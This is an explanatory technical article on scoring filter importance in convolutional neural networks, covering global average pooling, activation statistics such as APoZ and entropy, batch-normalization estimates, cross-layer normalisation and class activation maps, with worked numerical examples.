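# Measuring filter importance in convolutional networks with global average pooling and other activation statistics

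## Filters, feature maps and what importance can mean

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most common in image recognition, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer uses filters to detect small patterns in the output of the layer before it. A filter is a block of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the network classifies well. Large networks have thousands of filters. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) counts 4,224 in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014.

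Engineers prune such a network, meaning they delete some of its filters, to fit it onto a phone. Researchers who want to explain a network's answers ask which filters produced them. Both need a criterion, a formula that scores filters so they can be ranked by importance. The choice of criterion is still an open problem. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) names it as one of two core problems of filter pruning, along with deciding when to prune. The candidate that takes the least computation is the mean of each filter's output over a set of images, with a high mean treated as a sign of importance.

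### From an image to a class score

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A typical filter in the first layer is three positions wide, three high and three grids deep, so it has 27 weights. Starting at one corner of the image, the computer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a learned number called the bias. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. This operation, called convolution, produces a new grid with high numbers wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021) illustrates convolution with LeNet-5, an early network that read handwritten digits.

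Most networks since 2015 then standardise this grid. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed subtracting a mean μ from every value x, dividing by a standard deviation σ, and applying a learned scale γ (gamma) and shift β (beta):

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Each filter has its own γ and β, which apply equally at every position of its grid. During training, μ and σ come from the current small batch of images. Once training ends they are fixed, and the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition. Subtracting μ cancels any constant, so the bias becomes redundant and β takes over its role. Doubling all of a filter's weights also leaves y unchanged, because σ doubles too. In a network with batch normalization, the general level of a filter's output is therefore set by γ and β rather than by the size of its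 weights. AlexNet (2012) and the original VGG-16, which many of the experiments on filter importance use, are older than batch normalization and have only the bias.

The last step is the ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If a filter gives −2, −1, 3 and 5 at four positions, the ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 3 and 5. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map for that image, and its values are the filter's activations.

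A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, also called channels. Each filter in the next layer is therefore 64 grids deep, one for each map, and responds to combinations of the earlier patterns. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each filter spans 512 incoming maps and has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After the last convolutional layer, the network combines the final maps into one number per class, called the class score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

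### Pooled and average activation

Write f_k(x, y) for the activation of filter k at position (x, y) of a feature map with height H and width W. The filter's pooled activation on one image is the mean over all positions:

F_k = (1 / HW) · Σ f_k(x, y)

For the four values above it is 2. Its average activation is the mean of F_k over a set of N images:

A_k = (1 / N) · Σ F_k(image n)

If the filter's map for a second image is all zeros, its average activation over the two images is 1.

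Replacing a map by its mean is called global average pooling, or GAP. *Viraliency* (Alameda-Pineda, Pilzer and colleagues, 2017), a study of why some pictures spread on social networks, also defines it as a mean. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) defines the pooled value F_k as a sum. Within one layer, the two differ by a constant factor, which the weights of the next layer can absorb. The difference matters when comparing layers, because a 28 × 28 map has four times as many positions as a 14 × 14 map, so its sum is four times as large at the same mean.

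Lin, Chen and Yan introduced GAP in *Network in Network* (2013) as a layer of the network itself, replacing the fully connected layers at the end of networks of that time. In a fully connected layer, every input has a separate weight for every output. VGG-16 still had three such layers. The first connects 512 maps of 7 × 7 values to 4,096 outputs and has about 103 million of the network's roughly 138 million weights. At four bytes each, those 103 million weights take up more than 400 megabytes. The *Network in Network (NiN)* section of Dive into Deep Learning notes that an iPhone 4S had 512 megabytes of memory in total. GAP reduces each of the 512 maps to one number, so a single layer connecting them to 1,000 classes needs 512,000 weights. Lin, Chen and Yan also expected GAP to reduce overfitting and make the classification layer easier to interpret.

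Switching to GAP lowered accuracy only modestly for most networks. In 2015 Zhou, Khosla and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of several classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with one new convolutional layer, GAP and a single layer of class weights. The share of images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG. It rose more for AlexNet, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. Later designs such as ResNet routinely end in GAP.

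In a network of this kind the class score has a simple form. With w_k^c for the weight that links filter k to class c, and leaving out a constant,

S_c = Σ w_k^c · F_k

where the sum runs over all filters of the last convolutional layer.

GAP can also be used as a measurement. One can compute F_k for any layer of a trained network without changing the network, even if it has no GAP layer. When a GAP layer feeds the classifier, F_k is everything the classifier receives from filter k. In earlier layers, the next convolution receives the full feature map, so F_k may leave out information that later layers use. For example, a 4 × 4 map with the value 16 at a single position and zeros elsewhere has a pooled activation of 1, and so does a 4 × 4 map with the value 1 everywhere. A final GAP layer passes the same value to the classifier for both maps, but a convolutional layer in the middle of a network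 can treat them quite differently.

### Four questions in one

"How important is this filter?" can stand for at least four questions, each with its own measurement.

When the goal is to explain a single prediction, a filter's importance is its contribution to that prediction. In a network that ends in GAP, the contribution of a last-layer filter to class c is w_k^c · F_k, and these contributions add up to the class score. Earlier layers have no such exact split.

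An engineer about to delete the filter wants to know how much worse the network as a whole would perform without it. The removal effect measures this as the change in accuracy or loss over a set of images when the filter's output is set to zero. The loss is the penalty for wrong or unsure answers that training is meant to reduce. Molchanov and colleagues distinguish the signed change in loss from its absolute size. Under the signed measure, the first filter to delete is the one whose removal lowers the loss most, whereas under the absolute measure it is the one whose removal changes the loss least in either direction.

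Removing a filter can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed one filter that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. When all classes have equally many test images, the overall drop is the mean of the class drops, so a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points.

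Groups of filters show the same pattern. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed the 20 filters that mattered most for ski resorts from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4% to 53.5% (guessing gives 50%), while its accuracy over all classes dropped only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), however, reports that some units matter for most classes and others for a few. It also reports that the network recognised some classes better after a removal that harmed it overall.

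All these measurements leave the rest of the network unchanged. In practice, engineers usually train a pruned network further, which is called fine-tuning, so the relevant loss is the one that remains afterwards, which can be far smaller than the initial loss. *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) reports that randomly removing filter connections from VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, cut accuracy from 0.76 to 0.01, the same as guessing among 100 classes. A short period of retraining brought it back to 0.61.

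Because of this kind of recovery, final accuracy is poor evidence of how good a criterion is. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed a quarter of the filters from each convolutional layer of a VGG-16 with 69% accuracy on ImageNet, fine-tuning as they went. The network ended at 65.2% when they removed the filters with the lowest average activation and at 65.0% when they chose filters at random. They argue that a good criterion should also lead to a small drop in accuracy before fine-tuning and a fast recovery that needs little data.

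Later work supports the suspicion that retraining accounts for much of a pruned network's accuracy. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) found that, under equal conditions, newer criteria did about as well as ranking filters by the size of their weights, and that the length of fine-tuning strongly influenced the result. In the experiments of *SPRUNN* (2026), a different way of setting the learning rate (the size of the training steps) consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. So a filter's importance after fine-tuning depends partly on the retraining.

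An invented example allows the four measurements to be compared. A network with a final GAP layer sorts photographs into 100 classes, with equally many test images in each, and gets 76.0% right. One filter in its last convolutional layer responds to spoked wheels. On one photograph of a bicycle, the filter's pooled activation is 4 and its weight for "bicycle" is 0.5, so it contributes 2 of the 8 points in the class score, a large share for one filter among hundreds. Setting its output to zero lowers overall accuracy to 75.7%, a change an engineer would hardly notice. But the whole loss falls on two classes: accuracy drops from 80% to 56% on bicycles and by 6 points on unicycles. After fine-tuning, filters for frames and handlebars compensate for the missing filter, accuracy on bicycles returns to 79%, and overall accuracy again rounds to 76.0%.

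The filter is thus essential for one photograph and one class, but it matters little to the network as a whole and hardly at all once retraining is allowed. If it outputs 4 on bicycles and unicycles and 0 on everything else, its average activation over the whole test set is only 0.08. A filter that outputs 1 on every image would rank far above it by this measure.

### The detector intuition

The case for using average activation to measure importance starts from the ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero. A filter's map is therefore often mostly zeros, with positive values where the filter's pattern occurs, so the filter can be thought of as a detector. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so zeros contribute nothing. If a filter's map is zero everywhere on every image, removing the filter changes no output on those images. Using average activation as a proxy extends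 this reasoning to filters with low averages, on the assumption that a detector that rarely fires passes little to the next layer. Mittal and colleagues reason that such a filter can therefore do little to help the network tell classes apart.

There is good evidence that some filters are detectors. Bau and colleagues found a filter in their scene classifier that responds to airplanes, although no training label mentioned airplanes. On images from a different collection, a threshold on this filter separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But they applied the threshold to the filter's peak activation in each image, and a filter can have a high peak and a low mean, especially if the object it detects fills a small part of the picture and appears in few pictures.

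A filter that is quiet rather than silent may also still matter, because a small activation can be multiplied by a large weight in the next layer, and a low average can hide a strong response to a rare pattern, as with the spoked wheels. Molchanov and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that filters with small activations are unimportant, but this still needs to be tested by removing the filters. *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) draws on earlier pruning work for the principle that activations are a better basis for judging filters than weights alone. Molchanov and colleagues ranked the filters within each layer by average activation and compared this with the ranking by removal effect, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. The agreement was between 0.51 and 0.65 in four networks that they had fine-tuned to recognise birds or flowers,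 but only 0.09 in AlexNet on ImageNet.

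## Computing average activation and its alternatives

Measuring a filter's average activation requires choosing which images to use, where in the layer to read the values, how to reduce each map to one number, how to combine the images, and whether to rescale the results before comparing layers. Different choices can give different numbers for the same filter. The measurement takes little compute because the trained network stays fixed and each image passes through it only once. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) computed a set of channel statistics more elaborate than a plain average for networks trained on two collections of small images. This took 0.8 to 3.2 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

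### Choosing the images

A filter's average activation depends on the images used to compute it. The wheel filter from the invented example, which responds only to bicycles and unicycles, averages 0.08 when all classes are equally common, 4 on a set of bicycles, and 2 when half the photographs show bicycles and the rest show classes without wheels. An engineer who plans to prune the network therefore needs images like those the network will process in use. Someone studying the filter's role in a single class should average over that class alone.

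The number of images needed depends on how much the filter's output varies between them. The typical error of an average over N randomly drawn images is the standard deviation between images divided by √N. For the wheel filter, the standard deviation is 0.56, so the typical error with 100 images is 0.056, or 70% of the true average. There is also a 13% chance that a sample of 100 contains no bicycle or unicycle, in which case the filter looks dead. With 10,000 images, the typical error falls to 7% of the true average. For a filter that outputs 1 on every image, one image is enough. Small samples are thus least reliable for filters that respond to rare patterns.

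Drawing the same number of images from every class removes part of this error. In the example, one image per class gives exactly 0.08. In *An Entropy-based Pruning Method for CNN Compression*, Luo and Wu (2017) drew 10 training images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Molchanov and colleagues used 5,000 training images for AlexNet on ImageNet. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) used all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and noted that a larger set gives a more accurate measurement.

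Some recent pruning experiments worked with far fewer images, though none used average activation as the score. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) computes its score from activations. On a small VGG network for CIFAR-10, ten images, one per class, reproduced most of the pruning behaviour obtained with the full dataset. *Relative Repairability* (2026) uses activations to decide how much to prune from each layer. In a single run, increasing the number of images from 16 to 128 changed a ResNet-18's recovered accuracy by less than 0.4 points. But *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) reports that a VGG-16 kept a higher accuracy during pruning when the score was computed from more images.

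Accuracy after pruning tests the scores only indirectly, because it can hold steady while they change. For a more direct comparison, Safaai and colleagues sorted the filters of each layer into groups by four statistics, using samples of different sizes, and compared the groups with those from 5,000 images. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance-level agreement, the groups scored 0.30 with 100 images and only 0.36 with 2,000. They conclude that the rankings stabilise well before 5,000 images, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

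The choice of images can matter more than their number. *Post-Training Pruning for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps, not convolutional classifiers. Using more than 128 samples improved results little, but taking samples only from early or only from late steps gave clearly worse results than spreading them over the whole process. For a classifier, the closest equivalent to sampling only some of the steps is probably using images from only some of the classes.

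### Where in the layer to read the values

In a network with batch normalization, a filter's output can be measured at three points: after the convolution, after batch normalization, and after the ReLU.

A filter's raw outputs, before batch normalization, have an arbitrary scale because batch normalization cancels any rescaling of the filter's weights. Safaai and colleagues rescaled filter weights in three networks trained on CIFAR-100 and compared the filter rankings before and after using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Although 99.9% of predictions were unchanged, the rankings by variance of the raw outputs had a τ of only 0.26. The rankings by variance after batch normalization had a τ of 1.00. They tested the variance, but the mean of raw outputs has the same weakness because it also grows with the weights.

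Directly after batch normalization, the scale is meaningful, but the mean is uninformative. Over the data that determined μ, the standardised values average to zero, so the mean is β, which the network already stores. Positive and negative values also cancel when averaged before the ReLU. For example, a filter that outputs −10 at half of all positions and 10 at the other half averages 0 before the ReLU and 5 after it.

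The values after the ReLU are normally the right ones to average, because they are what the next layer receives. In a ResNet, however, the last convolution in each block has no ReLU of its own. The network adds the block's input to the convolution's output before applying the ReLU, so a high average after that ReLU may come from the input rather than the filter.

### Estimating the average without images

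Batch normalization makes it possible to estimate the average after the ReLU from γ and β alone. Suppose that a channel's outputs after batch normalization follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean β and standard deviation γ, where γ is positive. Each output can then be written as β + γt, where t follows the standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ReLU keeps the outputs for which t is greater than −β/γ and sets the rest to zero. Averaging what it keeps gives

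A = β · Φ(β/γ) + γ · φ(β/γ)

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the share of its area to the left of t. If γ is negative, its absolute value takes its place. For γ = 1 the results are:

| β (mean before the ReLU) | Mean after the ReLU | Share of zeros | Mean of the non-zero values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 16% | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 84% | 0.53 |

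A channel with β = −1 has a negative mean before the ReLU, but 16% of its values are positive and pass through.

*Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important* (Kim et al., 2021) uses this idea to score filters without any data. Its basic score is the expected absolute value of the activation, on the assumption that channels with large values have more influence on later layers. With a ReLU, this score equals A. With other activation functions, a numerical calculation from the same bell curve gives the expectation.

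The paper's evidence for the Gaussian assumption includes plots of one channel in a ResNet-56. As the number of test images increased from 1 to 10 to 100, the histogram of the channel's normalised values came closer to the bell curve. The paper justifies the assumption by the central limit theorem, given a large enough batch. However, that theorem is about sums and averages, and a larger batch only gives a smoother picture of the individual values' distribution. A better argument is that each value is a sum of many products. Even so, a detector for a rare object may produce a few very high values that would be almost impossible under a Gaussian, and the formula would then estimate its average inaccurately.

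Oh and colleagues found that the basic score needed a correction when many activations are zero, as is common with the ReLU. A filter that responds strongly but rarely gets a low average because most of its activations are zero. They divide A by the share of positive values, which gives the mean of the non-zero activations. This can reverse a ranking. For example, a weak, frequent filter with γ = 0.5 and β = 0 has a plain average of 0.20, while a strong, sparse one with γ = 2 and β = −2 has 0.17. After the correction, the frequent filter scores 0.40 and the sparse one 1.05.

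The drawback is that the corrected score ignores how often a filter is active. A filter with γ = 1 and β = −3 is active at about one position in 740 and has a plain average of 0.0004, but its corrected score is 0.28. Because γ and β reflect the mix of images used in training, the method also cannot give a filter's average for one class or for a new collection of photographs. It does not apply to AlexNet or the original VGG-16, which have no batch normalization.

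### Reducing a map to one number

For actual images, the next step is to summarise each feature map. The mean F_k is the usual summary, but there are several others. The table applies them to the two 4 × 4 maps from the previous section. Sums run over all H × W positions.

| Statistic | Formula | Single 16 | All ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (GAP) | F_k = (1 / HW) · Σ f_k(x, y) | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | √[(1 / HW) · Σ (f_k(x, y) − F_k)²] | 3.87 | 0 |
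| Maximum | largest f_k(x, y) | 16 | 1 |
| Top-N mean, N = 4 | (1 / N) · sum of the N largest values | 4 | 1 |
| Share of zeros | number of positions with f_k(x, y) = 0, divided by HW | 93.75% | 0% |

The mean is the only one of these statistics that is the same for both maps. It equals the fraction of non-zero positions multiplied by the mean of the non-zero values, which is 1/16 × 16 = 1 for the first map and 1 × 1 = 1 for the second. The mean therefore combines how much of the image a filter responds to with how strongly it responds.

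The maximum records only the strength of the response, but a single stray value can determine it. Top-N pooling is a compromise. It preserves the strength of the strongest responses however much of the map is empty, as long as the pattern covers at least N positions. With N = 1 it is the maximum, and with N = HW it is the mean. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues set N through a fraction η between 0 and 1:

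N = 1 + ⌈η · (HW − 1)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 14 × 14 map and η = 0.1, N is 21. Choosing η by hand for hundreds of channels would be tedious, so the network learns a separate value for each channel during training. Someone who only wants to measure a finished network has to choose η by hand.

The share of zeros measures only how rarely a filter responds. Hu and colleagues introduced it under the name Average Percentage of Zeros, or APoZ, and defined it over all positions and all N images at once:

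APoZ_k = (number of zeros in all N maps) / (N · HW)

Unlike with the other statistics, a high value here suggests an unimportant filter. Luo and Wu objected that this statistic does not count an activation of 0.0001 as zero, although such an activation has almost no effect. They also objected that a filter that outputs nearly the same positive value everywhere has no zeros, so it looks important even though it hardly helps tell images apart.

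### What the mean leaves out of the map

None of the five statistics depends on where in the map a value lies. Shuffling the positions changes none of them, though it could completely change what the next convolutional layer computes. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FcaNet*, described exactly what GAP retains by means of the discrete cosine transform, which the JPEG image format uses for compression. The transform rewrites a grid of H × W numbers as a sum of H × W wave patterns, from a flat one to rapidly alternating ones. Leaving out constant factors, the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v is

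C(u, v) = Σ f(i, j) · cos[πu(i + ½) / H] · cos[πv(j + ½) / W]

where i and j count rows and columns from zero. For the flat pattern, u and v are both 0 and both cosines equal 1, so C(0, 0) is simply the sum of the map, or HW times its mean. GAP therefore keeps the lowest-frequency component and discards the rest. On a 7 × 7 map, it keeps 1 component out of 49.

The mean loses no information about the map of all ones, because all the map's other components are zero. For the map with a single 16, C(0, 1) is 14.8 when the 16 is in the top left corner and −14.8 when it is in the top right corner. The mean is 1 in both cases, so it does not show on which side of the image the filter responded.

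Qin and colleagues also tested whether the discarded components are useful. In 49 experiments, they added channel attention, which computes one number per channel and uses it to strengthen or weaken that channel, to a trained ResNet-50 and trained the network further. Each experiment used a different component as the summary. ImageNet accuracy was 76.69% with the lowest component, which amounts to GAP, and 75.72% with the highest. All the others came within about half a point of GAP. The mean is therefore a sensible choice if only one component is available, but the others evidently carry usable information too. The experiment does not show which component would be best for ranking filters, because the network could adapt to each summary during training.

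### Combining the images

Average activation is the mean of the pooled activations. If all maps have the same size, averaging within each image first gives the same result as averaging over all positions in all images at once. Other statistics depend on how the images are combined. The mean of the peaks in each image describes a filter's typical strongest response, whereas the highest peak in the whole dataset may come from one unusual image and can only rise as more images are added.

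The standard deviation measures different things in the two orders. Molchanov and colleagues define it within a map, where it measures how unevenly a filter responds across an image. The standard deviation of the pooled activations instead measures how much the response differs between images. A filter that outputs a uniform 1 on half of the images and a uniform 3 on the other half has a standard deviation of 0 within every map but 1 between images.

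It is not necessary to store all the pooled activations to compute their variance, the square of the standard deviation. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, used Welford's algorithm, which updates a running mean m and a running sum of squares q after every sample. Applied to pooled activations, with F(n) for the value on image n, the steps are:

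m(n) = m(n − 1) · (n − 1) / n + F(n) / n

q(n) = q(n − 1) + [F(n) − m(n − 1)] · [F(n) − m(n)]

After N images, the variance is q(N) / (N − 1). For two images with pooled activations 2 and 0, the running mean goes from 2 to 1, q goes from 0 to 2, and the variance is 2. Berisha and colleagues worked mainly with vision transformers, a different type of image network, and used the variance as the score. They argue that replacing a unit's output with its mean produces an expected squared error exactly equal to the variance. A unit that always outputs the same value, however high, is therefore the safest to remove, provided the network keeps the constant.

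Luo and Wu's answer to the weaknesses of the share of zeros is also a measure of variation between images. They pool each map with GAP, sort a filter's pooled activations into m bins, and compute the entropy

H_k = −Σ p_i · log p_i

where p_i is the share of images in bin i. The entropy is 0 if all images fall into one bin and reaches its maximum, log m, if they spread evenly over all bins. For the wheel filter, with 98% of images in one bin and 2% in another, it is 0.10 with natural logarithms. For the filter that outputs 1 on every image it is 0. Entropy therefore reverses the order that average activation gives these two filters.

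The result depends on where the bins lie. If every filter has bins fitted to its own range, doubling its activations leaves the entropy unchanged. With the same bins for all filters, a weak filter may fall entirely into the lowest one. Entropy also takes no account of the classes, so a filter that responds to the brightness of a photograph can score highly even if brightness is useless for the task. Molchanov and colleagues tested a related measure that does use the labels. From binned activations, they estimated the mutual information between a filter's activation and the correct class as

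I = H(activation) + H(class) − H(activation, class)

where the last term is the entropy of the two taken together. It is 0 when knowing the activation tells one nothing about the class.

### Comparing filters from different layers

Average activations can be ranked directly within a layer but not across layers, because layers can have different scales. For example, multiplying all of one layer's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on those outputs by ten leaves the class scores unchanged but makes every average in the first layer ten times as high. A ranking across layers that doesn't correct for scale would then move that layer's filters up, even though their role hasn't changed.

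In practice, importance scores vary from layer to layer. In a VGG-16 that Molchanov and colleagues had fine-tuned to recognise birds, ranking filters by raw activation favoured the middle layers, while ranking them by weight size favoured the early ones. The share of zeros always lies between 0 and 100%, but it also varies with depth. Hu and colleagues found a mean of 31% in the second convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 93% in the last. A single cut-off at 90% would therefore select filters mostly from the last layers. Hu and colleagues instead set a separate cut-off for each layer, one standard deviation above that layer's mean.

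For scores such as average activation, Molchanov and colleagues divide each filter's value by the ℓ2 norm of its layer, the square root of the sum of squares:

Â_k = A_k / √(Σ A_j²)

ℓ2 normalisation divides each filter's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores over all filters in the same layer. Two filters with averages 3 and 4 get 0.6 and 0.8, and so do two filters in another layer with averages 0.03 and 0.04. The order within each layer stays the same. In the experiments, this brought the ranking across layers closer to the ranking by the effect of removing each filter. The experiments also included dividing by the plain sum of the scores (ℓ1 normalisation) and rescaling each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1 (min-max normalisation).

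Each method assumes something about how layers compare. Min-max normalisation gives every layer a lowest score of 0 and a highest score of 1, even if all the layer's filters are vital. ℓ2 normalisation tends to give lower scores to filters in wider layers. If all filters in a layer have the same average activation, each scores 0.125 in a layer of 64 filters but only 0.044 in a layer of 512. Deleting the lowest-scoring filters across the network will then remove more from the wide layers, which may or may not be the layers that can spare them.

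## Reading one prediction through pooled activations

In a network that ends in GAP and a single linear layer, the filters' contributions w_k^c · F_k add up to the class score, apart from a constant. With that constant, called the bias and written b_c, the score is

S_c = Σ w_k^c · F_k + b_c

After the ReLU, F_k is never negative, so the sign of the weight determines whether the filter raises or lowers the class score. The bias is the score when every F_k is zero. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero in their networks because it hardly affected classification.

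Setting the filter's output to zero removes only its term from each sum, and no later layer can dampen or amplify the change, so each class score drops by exactly the filter's contribution.

### A cat, a dog and three filters

Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs has three filters in its last convolutional layer and no biases. For one photograph, the numbers are:

| Filter | Pooled activation | Weight to cat | Weight to dog | Contribution to cat | Contribution to dog | Cat minus dog |
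|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The softmax turns the scores 1.5 and 1.1 into a probability of 60% for "cat". Filter A has by far the highest pooled activation, but removing it lowers both scores by 0.4, so the probability stays at 60%. Removing B lowers it to 35%, which changes the answer to "dog". Removing C, whose pooled activation is a twentieth of A's, raises the probability to 73%.

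A's contribution to "cat" also has the same magnitude as C's, but the opposite sign. Multiplying activation by weight is therefore not enough to find the filters behind a prediction, because the contributions to the other class also matter.

### Comparing contributions between classes

The softmax computes the probability of class c as

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_d)

where the sum runs over all classes d. Adding the same number t to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(t), which cancels. Dividing both by exp(S_c) instead gives

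P(c) = 1 / Σ exp(−(S_c − S_d))

and only differences between scores remain. The contribution of filter k to the choice of "cat" over "dog" is therefore (w_k^cat − w_k^dog) · F_k, the last column of the table.

Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that even the sign of a single contribution can be arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from both of B's weights changes them to −0.5 and −1.5. B then counts against both "cat" and "dog", although it is still the network's only evidence for a cat. The difference between its contributions is still 1.0, and every probability is unchanged.

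Ordinary training limits this effect. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For one image, its gradient with respect to w_k^c is F_k · (P(c) − 1) if c is the correct class and F_k · P(c) if it is not. These gradients add up to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the mean of a filter's weights across classes. The mean stays at its random starting value, normally close to zero, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it further. In a network with 1,000 classes, a large positive contribution therefore usually favours a class over the average class. But it may not help to choose between two similar classes, because a filter for fur can have high weights for every breed of cat and dog.

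Conversely, a filter that doesn't affect the choice between two classes can still affect the probability of a third. Suppose the network also has a class "car", with a weight of −0.5 for filter A and 0 for the other two filters. The car score is −2.0, and the probabilities for cat, dog and car are 59%, 39% and 2%. Removing A changes them to 50%, 33% and 17%. The ratio of cat to dog stays the same, but "car" becomes more likely because A had been lowering its score.

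We can get a single number per filter by subtracting its average contribution over all classes from its contribution to a given class. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) uses this subtraction for maps, but it works equally well for filters. With three classes, the contributions to "cat" become 0.80 for A, 0.83 for B and −0.33 for C. A's value now reflects its role in ruling out cars, but doesn't show that A is irrelevant to the choice between cat and dog, so the right comparison depends on the question.

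### Class activation maps

The same class score can also be split by position instead of by filter. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2015 by inserting the definition of the pooled activation into the score and exchanging the two sums:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1 / HW) · Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y) + b_c

S_c = (1 / HW) · Σ_(x,y) [Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y)] + b_c

The exchange works because a filter has the same weight at every position. Zhou and colleagues call the expression in square brackets the class activation map:

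M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y)

Its mean over all positions, plus the bias, is the class score. Suppose the three filters of the example have 2 × 2 feature maps:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Filter B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Filter C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Map for cat | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
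| Map for dog | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Cat minus dog | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | 0.4 |

The evidence for a cat is at the top left, where filter B responds, and the evidence for a dog is at the bottom right. Filter A adds 0.4 to every position of both class maps, so it cancels out when one map is subtracted from the other.

Setpal and Liu call such difference maps ContrastiveCAMs. They prove that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map changes no probability, so one class's map alone does not determine the prediction, whereas the difference maps do. If the difference maps are zero at some position for every rival class, the activations there have no influence on the prediction. However, these positions are in the last feature maps, and in a deep network each one depends on a large part of the photograph.

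Researchers usually display a class activation map as a coloured overlay. They enlarge it to the size of the image, set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 100%. *CAPE* (2024) points out that maps rescaled separately cannot be compared across classes. In the example, the top left corner reaches 100% in both class maps, although its values before rescaling are 6.4 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog".

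The method can also be applied to time series. Lu, Costard and colleagues (2020), in *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks*, used it on a network that classifies five-second recordings of rats' brain activity, where the positions are moments in time. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues extend the method beyond average pooling, giving the corresponding maps for networks that end in maximum or top-N pooling. With maximum pooling, each filter appears in the class map only at its peak, because the rest of its feature map never reaches the classifier.

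### How well the maps locate objects

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on the localisation task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, in which a program must name the main object and draw a box around it. They used one of the networks they had rebuilt with GAP, a version of the 2014 classifier GoogLeNet. They had removed some of its later layers so that the final maps had 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7, and they trained it on class labels without any boxes. To draw a box, they kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and enclosed the largest connected region. The program could make five guesses per image, one for each of its five most probable classes.

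| Method (2014 test images) | Boxes used in training | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | No | 42.9% |
| Class activation maps, hand-made rule for several boxes | No | 37.1% |
| Gradients with respect to pixels | No | 46.4% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

The often-quoted 37.1% depends on a rule that draws a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and a loose box for the third. Without this rule, the maps still did better than the pixel gradients but much worse than the same architecture trained with boxes.

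Zhou and colleagues also compared GAP with maximum pooling. The two networks classified almost equally well, but localisation error on the validation images was 43.0% with GAP and 45.3% with maximum pooling. Their explanation is that a mean rises with every part of the object that the filters detect, whereas a maximum depends only on the most distinctive part.

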